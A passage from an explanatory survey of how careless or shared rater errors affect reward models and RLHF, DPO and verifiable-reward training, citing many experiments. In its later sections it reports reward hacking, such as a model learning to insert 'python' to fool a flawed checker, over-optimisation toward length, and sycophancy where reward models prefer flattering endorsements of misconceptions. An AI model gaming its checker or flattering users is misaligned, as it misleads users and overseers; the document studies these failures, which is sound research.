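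When a rater misclicks on such a pair, training under the plain formula pulls the two scores together almost as strongly as a single label can. With the extra term, the misclick has a probability of 5%, and the pull is less than a thousandth as strong. The scores of an obvious pair can then stay far apart despite occasional misclicks.

Kaufmann and colleagues also describe unreliable raters with a rationality coefficient, which multiplies every score before it enters the formula. A coefficient of 0.5 reduces a gap of 10 to 5, and the rater should then err about once in 150 tries. The coefficient suits a rater who has trouble telling the answers apart, while the error term suits one who sometimes doesn't look at them.

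It is unclear how much the error term helped. Christiano and colleagues list it among several changes that had proved useful in early experiments, but in their published tests they removed or altered only other parts of the method. They also assumed the 10% figure rather than measuring it in their contractors.

Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with error-free labels generated from the game score, which gives a rough idea of how useful the human labels were. On most Atari games, the contractors' labels worked about as well as the same number of error-free labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer error-free labels. The researchers suggest mistakes, disagreements between contractors and an uneven pace of work as possible causes. On one robot task, the human labels did better than the error-free ones, apparently because the contractors had been asked to favour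 a robot that stood upright.

### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu measured how randomly swapped labels affect reward models for chatbots. He took 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF and swapped the labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. He then tested the models on 8,552 other pairs, whose labels he left unchanged. He used two networks, DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion. To see how much the results varied by chance, he trained the smaller network five times at each swap rate and the larger one three times.

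The average reward margin on the test pairs fell steadily as the swap rate rose. Wu estimated from a fitted curve that the margin halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for the smaller network and 32.6% for the larger. The smaller network's pairwise accuracy fell much more slowly at first, dropping by 0.9 percentage points at a swap rate of 10%, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. It fell to chance only at 50%, a drop of 17.4 points.

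Wu describes accuracy as "virtually unchanged" at the swap rates that halve the margin. That is fair at 10% but generous at 30%, where the smaller network's accuracy dropped 4.5 points. It started only about 17 points above chance, so it lost a quarter of its advantage over chance.

The flip rates at which the margins halved don't quite match what a perfect fit to the label shares would produce. With a perfect fit, a reward model's margin on close pairs would halve at a flip rate of 25%, and its margin on clear pairs would halve sooner. The smaller network's average margin halved below 25%, and the larger one's halved well above it. A perfect fit was unlikely because these networks went through the data only once, with one label per pair.

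Wu warns that his halving points should be read against the total noise, including the errors already in HH-RLHF. On his estimate of 10–15% for those, the total flip rate was about 23–26% when the smaller network's margin halved and 36–38% for the larger one. (These totals are slightly less than simple addition would give, because some swaps correct a label that was already wrong.)

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) had earlier found much the same pattern in more datasets. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, they flipped labels in HH-RLHF and three other preference datasets and trained reward models from four starting networks. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. They still mostly picked the right answer, but with less and less confidence, as the probabilities behind their choices moved towards 0.5.

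Those percentages are less impressive than they look. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, random guessing, at 50%, would retain 71% of it. The lowest figure, 78.9%, came from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HH-RLHF. If its best accuracy were 70%, that model would have ranked only about 55% of pairs correctly.

The same figure complicates Wu's suggestion that larger reward models may withstand more noise. On HH-RLHF, this version of Llama 2 kept less of its accuracy than networks with 350 million and 1 billion parameters. A version of the same size that had already been trained for chat kept 92.7% of its accuracy, the most of the four, so a network's earlier training may matter more than its size.

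*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also tested random labels, which are closer to inattentive clicking than swapped labels are. Replacing a quarter of the training labels with random ones lowered an 8-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on a standard benchmark from 84% to 80%, and replacing half lowered it to 76%. Accuracy fell by more than the average on reasoning questions and on deliberately difficult chat questions.

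### A growing reliance on length

On the simplest account, randomly flipped labels make a reward model less confident about everything it has learned, and most of Wu's results fit this. As he raised the share of flipped labels from 0% to 50%, the share of test pairs that the model ranked correctly and confidently fell from 39% to almost zero, while the share it ranked confidently but wrongly did not rise.

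Length was an exception. With the original labels, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.22 at swap rates of 10% and 20%, and to 0.29 at 30%. Even at 0.29 the relationship is weak, with length accounting for about 8% of the variation in scores, up from under 3% before the swaps.

Wu reports a larger rise in correlation, from 0.16 to 0.39, but the two numbers come from different formulas. The 0.16 measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, while the 0.39 is based only on rankings. By the straight-line measure, the correlation at a swap rate of 50% was 0.15, about the same as at the start.

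The rise is odd because random swaps don't favour long answers. One possible explanation is that length is easy to learn, so the model still picks up a weak preference for longer answers from noisy labels when it no longer learns subtler lessons about content. Answer B's length is plain from any label that names it, but the model may need many good labels to learn that a missing kidney warning matters. This can't explain the result at 50%, where the ranking still followed length even though the labels carried no information about content or length. Wu takes this to mean that a reward model trained on pure noise doesn't give random scores. Some of the tendency to follow length may come from the network's earlier training.

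### When the swaps fall on close pairs

Raters contradict each other more on close pairs, so errors in real data are probably not spread evenly. Wu therefore also swapped labels selectively, on the 30% of pairs with the largest reward margins in one condition and the 30% with the smallest in another.

Swapping the labels on close pairs almost destroyed the signal in both networks, while swapping them on clear pairs left it largely intact. After the close pairs were swapped, the smaller network ranked 40% of test pairs the opposite way from the version trained on the original labels. The figure was 23% when clear pairs were swapped and about 20% when the same number of pairs were swapped at random. Random swapping had a comparable effect only when it changed half the labels, which raised the figure to 44%.

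Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs are far more harmful than errors on clear ones, and that people are least likely to hold firm preferences about the ambiguous pairs. But the experiment corrupted more of those labels than carelessness would. To change 30% of all labels, Wu reversed *every* label in the closest 30% of pairs. Raters who clicked at random on close pairs would reverse about half of those labels. The labels would then carry no information about those pairs, instead of consistently wrong information.

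The difference seems to matter a great deal. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs of answers in place of human raters. In the noisy version, they drew each label at random using probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula, so near-ties were mislabeled almost half the time and clear pairs rarely were. Overall, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

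Aouad and colleagues then trained small reward models on these labels, used them for best-of-N selection, and had the 70-billion-parameter model score the results. The gain still grew with the number of labels, following the same formula, the square root of the logarithm of that number. The points fitted the formula somewhat less closely, and they suspect that more labels are needed before the noise averages out. The noise may also have reduced the gain, since a curve of the same shape can sit lower. Still, although a third of the labels were wrong, mostly on close pairs, nothing like Wu's near-total loss occurred. The most likely reason is that the errors were random within the close pairs, while Wu's all pointed the wrong way.

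Flipping the labels on close pairs can even help. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) treated most labels as wrong in the 10% of pairs with the lowest average preference difference, and flipping those labels reduced the damage they did. The harm from flipping labels on close pairs therefore depends on how accurate the original labels were.

### Scores that rise whatever happens

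Wu used best-of-N selection to test how damage to a reward model affects the answers it selects. He took 200 questions from HH-RLHF and had a language model write 64 answers to each. Each reward model then selected its highest-scoring answer from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to all 64. Wu scored the selected answers with a gold reward model trained on the original labels.

When a reward model trained on unswapped labels chose the answers, the gold score rose by 0.335. The gain shrank as the swap rate increased, and at 50% it was effectively zero, so choosing from 64 answers was no better than taking one at random. But each reward model's *own* score for its chosen answers kept rising as N grew, even when half of its training labels had been swapped.

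That rise was inevitable because the highest of 64 scores is larger, on average, than the highest of four, even if the scores are meaningless. If a reward model gave every answer a random score from a bell curve, the highest of four would average about one standard deviation above the mean and the highest of 64 about 2.3. A developer who watches only the reward model's scores will therefore see them rise steadily whether or not the answers are getting better.

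The gold reward model is a limited measure of quality because it learned from HH-RLHF's original labels, including any errors, and itself slightly favors long answers. The gain of 0.335 is also inflated, because reward models trained on the same labels both selected and scored the answers. The test measures how far swapped labels moved the selection away from what the original labels would have produced, not how people would have rated the answers.

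### Why an accuracy check can miss the damage

A reward model that scores the good ibuprofen answer 0.2 higher than the bad one gets the same pairwise accuracy as one that scores it 4 higher. Randomly flipped labels shrink these gaps before reversing them, so accuracy is one of the last things to change.

The size of the gaps between a reward model's scores can affect training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. This holds even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly, and a less accurate reward model whose scores are further apart can produce a better policy in the same training time.

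However, a small margin doesn't prove damage. Razin and colleagues note that developers commonly rescale rewards to a standard spread, and Christiano and colleagues did so too. If label noise only halved every score, rescaling would restore the scores, and best-of-N selection would pick the same answer even without rescaling. The loss in Wu's best-of-N test must therefore have come from changes in the ranking.

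Rescaling can't restore the balance between quality and everything else that affects a score. Suppose a good answer scores 2 points above a poor one, and irrelevant features such as length and phrasing typically move a score by 1 point. If label noise cuts the quality gap to 1 point and leaves the effect of irrelevant features unchanged, doubling all the scores makes both 2 points. The irrelevant features will now often decide which of 64 answers comes first.

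Accuracy should reflect some of these changes in ranking, but gains and losses partly cancel. At a swap rate of 10%, Wu's smaller network ranked 11.3% of test pairs the opposite way from the version trained on the original labels, while its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Together, these figures imply that about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because two networks trained on identical labels from different random starting points also disagree on some pairs. Even so, two reward models with almost the same accuracy may choose different answers for many users.

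Test labels can be wrong too. If a reward model ranks a share a of pairs correctly and a share η of the test labels are flipped, its measured accuracy is (1 − 2η)a + η, the same formula as before. With 25% of the test labels flipped, a perfect reward model scores 75%, and a true drop of 10 points is measured as 5. Wu added no errors to his test pairs, so a developer whose careless raters labelled both the training and test pairs would have more trouble seeing the problem than he did.

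Experiments that compare reward models with the policies they produce also find that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to the policy's performance. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relationship between the two, and reward models of similar accuracy led to policies of different quality. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) attributes this partly to the fact that accuracy treats all wrong rankings as equally harmful, although some do little harm to the policy and a few even help it. Versions of the measure that weight errors by their harm usually predicted the policy's performance better, but sometimes still predicted it poorly.

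Comparing the swapped and unswapped reward models pair by pair is a more sensitive check than comparing their average accuracy. When Wu did this with one model of each kind, he detected a swap rate of 10% in 64% of comparisons and a rate of 20% every time. A test that used five models of each kind detected every rate he tried. Both methods need a reward model trained on labels known to be clean, which a developer with careless raters doesn't have.

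## How random rater error changes the quality of the trained model

Randomly flipped labels shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores more than they change how it ranks answers. The effect on the policy depends partly on the penalty strength β. If answers A and B start out equally probable, the ideal policy's odds of giving A are the odds of A in the labels, raised to the power 1/β. If 90% of raters prefer A and β is 0.1, the policy gives A more than 99.99% of the time, whether the flip rate is zero or 10%. If only 60% prefer A, with the same β, a flip rate of 25% lowers A's probability from 98% to 88%.

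This calculation assumes unlimited labels on a single pair, but a real policy learns from a limited number of labels and then answers questions that no rater has seen. To measure how much rater error lowers its quality, researchers have deliberately flipped labels and trained models on the altered labels.

### An experiment with known noise

Gao and colleagues ran an early controlled study of this kind. They trained T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to reply helpfully in a conversation. For each task they also trained an 11-billion-parameter "gold reward model" on real human preference labels and treated its scores as the truth.

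The small model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these into four pairs. The gold reward model labeled the better answer in each pair. The researchers then corrupted a chosen share of these labels before training the small model on them with DPO. They measured the win rate, here the share of test prompts on which the gold reward model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's. A win rate of 50% means that training did not improve the model on this measure.

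The simulations used three kinds of noise. The first flipped every label with the same probability, like a misclick. The second followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so it mostly affected pairs of answers with similar scores. The third added a random amount to each answer's score before the comparison, to imitate a rater who misjudges quality.

Below a noise rate of 30%, each 10-point increase in noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved on the starting model when 45% of the labels were wrong, but at 50% it made the model slightly worse.

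The number of labels may explain why quality fell sharply only at high flip rates. By the rule in the previous section, a set of labels with a flip rate of η is worth about (1 − 2η)² times as many clean ones. The summarisation data had 93,000 training entries, so four pairs for each would give about 370,000 labels. At a flip rate of 30%, these are worth roughly 60,000 clean labels, which may still be enough. At 40% they are worth 15,000, at 45% fewer than 4,000, and at 50% none. This rough estimate suggests that a developer with a small dataset would see quality fall steeply at a lower flip rate.

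The three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same rate, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate matters rather than the type. One reason may be that the types become similar when noise is high. To reach a 45% noise rate on the summaries, the second method had to divide every score gap by 8. An answer 2 points better than its rival then wins only 56% of the time, so even pairs with a clear winner are labelled almost at random. None of the three methods favoured answers with a particular feature, such as length, so the conclusion doesn't extend to errors that raters share.

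The experiment is also limited in what it shows about people because the gold reward model both labelled the pairs and judged the results, so any mistakes it had learned from human raters counted as correct. Gao and colleagues cite other reward models for the same summarisation task that disagreed with the reference choices on 21–27% of pairs. Their "0% noise" therefore means perfect agreement with the gold model, which may disagree with careful readers fairly often.

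Constraining training more strongly did not undo the damage. Raising β generally did not help and sometimes lowered the win rate, and a higher dropout rate (which switches off more of the network at random during training) clearly hurt. Removing pairs with similar scores from the gold reward model helped against the second and third kinds of noise, even when it discarded more than half the data. It did not help against uniform random flips, because these were just as common among the clear pairs that remained. The filter also relied on the gold reward model's scores, which real developers don't have.

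### Later results vary widely

Later experiments with DPO also found losses, but of very different sizes. The table shows win rates at several added flip rates. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tested two models against their own starting versions. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) averaged each result over ten training runs.

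| Experiment | Data | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unbiased Alignment*, first model | HH-RLHF | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| *Unbiased Alignment*, second model | HH-RLHF | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| *Unbiased Alignment*, first model | Reddit summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| *Unbiased Alignment*, second model | Reddit summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
| *On Symmetric Losses* | HH-RLHF | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% |
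| *On Symmetric Losses* | UltraFeedback | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |

Two of the HH-RLHF experiments start from almost the same win rate, but flipping 40% of the labels lowered one model's win rate by 15.6 points and the other's by 4.9. The same share of careless labels evidently doesn't always reduce quality by the same amount. The model, the judge and the training settings can all affect the result. As in the label-swapping experiment described earlier, the flips were added to any errors already in the labels.

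A win rate against the starting model can understate the harm from flipped labels, because almost any useful training improves on that model. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead compared models trained on partly flipped labels with a model trained by the same method on unflipped labels. An AI judge preferred the model trained with 10% of labels flipped in 45.9% of comparisons and the model trained with 30% flipped in only 34.5%, where 50% would mean equal quality.

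Safety training seems at least as vulnerable. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found that every method it tested got worse, and that ordinary DPO was among the highly sensitive ones.

As the previous section suggested, a developer might compensate for smaller score gaps by lowering β. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, training GPT-2-large, an older language model, to write film reviews with a particular sentiment. With 10% or 30% of labels flipped, the model moved away from its starting point more slowly and earned less reward after the same amount of training. With 40% flipped, a lower β let it move further, but it still did not match the model trained on unflipped labels, so the flips had evidently done more than slow it down.

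### When the score rises and quality falls

A policy can earn higher scores from the reward model while its answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Typically, the score and the true quality of the answers rise together at first, then quality levels off and falls while the score keeps rising.

A reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error, so the answers with the highest scores tend to be both good and overrated. Suppose quality and error are unrelated and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 64 answers then scores about 3.3 points above average, but only half of that, about 1.7 points, is real quality. If noisier labels triple the variance of the error, the top answer's score rises to 4.7 points above average, while its quality drops to 1.2.

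In this example, choosing from more answers still improves quality, but more slowly. Quality falls only if something that raises the score also makes answers worse, as added length could. In the label-swapping experiment, reward models' scores became more closely tied to length as the share of swapped labels rose from zero to 30%. Even if this link is weak, a policy can raise its score by adding words long after they stop being useful.

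Random rater error has two opposing effects on over-optimisation. It makes the reward model less accurate, so the policy gains less real quality from each increase in score. It also shrinks the gaps between scores, so under a fixed penalty the policy stays closer to its starting point, which offers some protection. Developers who rescale rewards to a standard spread lose that protection without making the reward model more accurate.

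Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found signs of the harmful effect when they built *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator that replaces human raters with AI ones. To imitate variation among people, they used simulated raters with different prompts and models, and flipped 25% of the resulting labels at random. Policies trained on these labels over-optimised, as did policies trained on real human labels. Their win rates rose and then fell as optimisation against the reward model increased. Policies trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt without added flips did not show the same decline. This suggests that a simulation with perfectly consistent raters can hide over-optimisation, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the flips, because the raters' prompts and models also varied.

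Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested a defence in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained several reward models on the same labels from different random starting points, and used a larger gold reward model to measure true quality. One version gave each answer the lowest score any of the models gave it. Another used the average score minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. Both make it harder for an answer to score well just because one model overrates it.

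The experiment tested both clean labels and labels with 25% flipped. In both cases, cautious scores from several reward models almost eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-N selection and improved final quality by up to 70% over a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, they reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented it. This is good evidence that over-optimisation under random label noise is treatable, but much weaker evidence about shared error, because reward models that learn the same mistake from the same labels will not disagree about it.

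### Automatic checkers that make mistakes

Mathematics and programming allow a cleaner test of noisy feedback, because the right answer is known. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the reward model. It compares the policy's final answer with an answer key, or runs the policy's code through tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO, a common training method, has the policy write several answers to each problem, then makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

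Checkers also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of these mistakes and describe them with two rates. The false positive rate ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and the false negative rate ρ⁻ is the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the mistakes are otherwise random, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

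J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

When both rates equal η, J is 1 − 2η, which is also the factor by which flipped labels shrink the majority's lead among raters. Learning should slow as J falls, stop when J is zero, and reverse when J is negative.

Some models still learn well despite a great deal of this noise. The review describes an experiment by Lv and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B, a model about nine times the size of T5-Large. Before training, it solved 4.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It reached 75.9% with accurate rewards and 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed. When half were reversed, it learned nothing. Gao and colleagues' experiment showed a similar pattern, with a modest loss at first and complete failure at 50%.

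But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed in the same experiment when only 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Gupta and Joshi also report that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in tests with a fixed amount of training and a penalty on movement. The harm also depends on whether the errors are grouped. In training on programming problems, reversing the rewards for a whole group of answers together did little harm at rates up to 15%, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Raters' misclicks are probably more like the individual reversals, since each one affects a single comparison.

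Errors that the policy can trigger do far more damage than random ones. Egashira and colleagues, also in the review, gave a model arithmetic problems and a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". In an extreme case of over-optimisation, the model learned to include the word, and its true accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with an accurate checker. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. The review concludes that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' results, because all three of their noise types were random.

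Real checkers make both kinds of error, and how often they make each depends on their design. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an AI judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Rejecting a correct answer mainly means the policy misses a chance to learn, but accepting a wrong one can teach it something false, especially if the policy can learn what leads the judge to accept wrong answers.

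A noisy checker can easily look harmless. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied the two error rates separately while training a model to write programs. The model's average test score peaked at 0.892 with both rates at 5%, and still reached 0.781 with both at 50%, when the checker's verdict was no better than a coin toss. The model can't have learned which programs worked from those verdicts. Much of the score at 50% probably reflects what the model could do before training, perhaps with some improvement from a separate penalty for badly formatted answers. Both figures are peaks, and most of the training runs were not repeated.

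### Training on random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the extreme case of random error by replacing the checker with a process that gave every answer a 50% chance of a reward, regardless of its content. After 300 training steps, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Accurate rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong answer raised it by 24.1.

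Inattentive raters may still matter even if random rewards work nearly as well as accurate ones. The coin tosses contained no information about mathematics, so any real improvement had to come from the model itself, the training method or the test. The same random rewards generally either had no effect on models from the Llama and OLMo families or made them worse.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the Qwen model's increased use of Python code. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 61% of problems right when it wrote code and 28% when it reasoned only in words. Under random rewards, the share of solutions with code rose as high as 95.6%, and accuracy rose with it.

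Much of the gain was also possible without any training. Making the Qwen model begin every solution with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Training with accurate rewards affected the Qwen model differently. Its use of code rose at first, then declined as its reasoning in words improved, which suggests that it was learning something new.

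Random rewards are equally likely to go to good and bad answers, so it is less clear why they should strengthen a habit. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much each update can change a word's probability. The limit is proportional to the current probability, so with a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They argue that this favours what the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, though some runs improved and others got worse by chance.

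Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the gain but offered another explanation, that the model had already been trained on the test problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model completed any problems word for word in a newer set, which was published too late to be in the Qwen model's training data.

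They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Accurate rewards steadily improved the Qwen model on these problems, but random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. The official chat format also lowered the untrained model's score, so some of the apparent learning was just the model recovering from an unsuitable format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise such studies on related grounds, arguing that reinforcement learning should at least beat good prompting of the original model.

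*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the trained networks' internals and also found signs of memorisation in two Qwen models but none in Llama or OLMo. Memorisation may not explain all the gains, however, because Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report that random rewards improved some Llama models as well. They also calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything directly. In their account, clipping makes the policy more predictable, which can help or hurt depending on the model. They cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve models and sometimes made them worse.

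The explanations conflict, but none of them involves the random rewards teaching the model mathematics. If a model already has a useful habit or remembers the answers, training may raise its score by strengthening its existing tendencies. The same process could strengthen a bad habit. Random feedback doesn't distinguish good habits from bad ones, so it gives no reason to expect that a model that omits kidney warnings will start to include them.

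Accurate rewards also had a clearer advantage on new problems. Shao and colleagues tested the Qwen model on AIME 2025, a competition held after the developers had trained all of these models. The weak and random rewards changed its accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, while accurate rewards raised it by much more. In the revised version of their work, they say that large gains from random rewards need not reflect real improvement in ability.

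### What simulated flips leave out

Most of these experiments used a computer to corrupt labels, usually with the same chance of error for every label. Real lapses probably come in clusters. Suppose that raters who click at random label every question about drug interactions, a tenth of the dataset, and that careful raters label everything else correctly. Half the labels on drug interactions are then wrong, so they carry no information, and the policy has to rely on whatever it learned elsewhere. Yet the overall flip rate is only 5%, a level at which the experiments above would predict little loss of quality.

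*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulated rater error somewhat more realistically by making the chance of a flipped label depend on the example. Models trained with DPO and a related method, SimPO, got worse rapidly as the share of flipped labels grew. However, a formula for which examples confuse people can leave out much of what a tired rater does.

Random flips also don't reproduce the errors that raters share. Raters who skim the two ibuprofen answers will tend to pick the long one, whereas simulated flips would result in the short answer being wrongly chosen about as often as the long one.

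## Shortcuts that raters share, and the traits a model acquires from them

A rater can see in a second that one answer is longer or sounds more confident, but needs several minutes, and probably some outside reading, to check whether ibuprofen interferes with a blood-pressure tablet. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, cite earlier research in which annotators looked for ways to make a task easier. They argue that this draws people towards surface features such as fluency and away from things that take work to check, such as facts. Hurried raters who rely on the same features will tend to make the same errors.

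### How a shared shortcut reverses the order

Suppose that careful raters choose the accurate answer 70% of the time, and that 30% of all labels come from raters who are in too much of a hurry to read. If the hurried raters click at random, half of their clicks still land on the accurate answer. Its share of the labels is then

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64

If the hurried raters always choose the longer answer, and the longer answer is wrong, the share is

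0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.49

The accurate answer wins easily in the first case and narrowly loses in the second, although both have the same number of careless labels. Buying more labels makes both results more certain. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1) and two answers that start out equally probable, the ideal policy gives the accurate answer 99.7% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second.

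A shortcut that raters share can reverse the majority preference, which random clicking can't do. The closer careful raters are to an even split, the fewer careless labels this takes. If 90% of careful raters prefer the accurate answer, a shortcut that favors the less accurate one has to determine about 44% of the labels to reverse the majority. If only 55% prefer the accurate answer, 10% is enough.

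On pairs where the longer answer is accurate, the same shortcut raises that answer's share of the labels to 79%. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the labels favour the accurate answer 64% of the time on average, the same as with random clicking. A developer who measured only the overall accuracy of the labels could not tell whether raters were using the shortcut or clicking at random.

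The reward models would differ, though. Suppose a reward model gives fixed points for accuracy and for length. With only careful raters, it would give 0.85 points for accuracy and none for length. Random clicking would lower the points for accuracy to 0.58 and leave length at zero. With the shortcut, the best fit is 0.64 points for accuracy and 0.68 for length, so a policy can increase its reward by writing more.

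There are signs that models pick up such shortcuts in practice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained a model against a reward model built from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The trained model produced longer answers of lower quality. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human-written ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference to a wordy, chatty style. Early summarisation models may have learned in the same way to copy whole sentences from the source text, another feature that is easy to judge. Random errors could add to the problem, since they can also increase a reward model's reliance on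 length.

None of these studies varied how much time raters had, so they don't show that haste caused the preference for length. People may prefer long answers even when they have plenty of time.

### Confident answers hide errors

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone makes people miss errors. They gave several language models a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic". Crowdworkers then marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, which included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For comparison, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

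Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the gap was wider for assertive answers. But the crowdworkers reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers concede that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, but a difference in strictness alone would not explain why the two groups disagreed about whether cautious answers had more errors than ordinary ones.

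Plain inattention doesn't explain the result well. In a related experiment, the researchers planted answers that belonged to a different question. Crowdworkers rated these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. This kind of check can identify raters who click without looking, but not those who read a false statement and find it convincing.

Crowdworkers took another shortcut when rating the planted answers. They marked these answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the question being asked. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form a good or bad impression of an answer, and that this impression affects how they judge everything else about it.

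A separate group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, which is closer to what a reward model learns from. Refusing to answer lowered this score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The scores also correlated strongly with assertiveness (0.68, where 1 is a perfect relationship), but confident answers may sometimes be better, so the correlation alone doesn't prove bias.

Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that the trained model becomes more assertive too. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people scored equally highly, while Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive. But the two models differed in size, data and training method, any of which could explain this. A proper test would train copies of one model in different ways.

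### Agreeing with the user

People often reveal what they believe when they ask a question, so whether an answer agrees with them is another quick cue for raters. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user, using 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, and fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from them.

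The statistical model predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped an answer, so the raters evidently weren't generally choosing flattery over truth.

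Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts stating 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored a sycophantic answer, which persuasively endorsed the misconception, above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The researchers had used a similar reward model to select each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts, so the test was harder than one with ordinary answers would be.

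Crowdworkers who compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections also tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This was probably because they couldn't tell which answer was true, since they were judging somebody else's question and had no internet access. More time would not have helped them much without a way to look things up.

But users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. The table gives the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less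 agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

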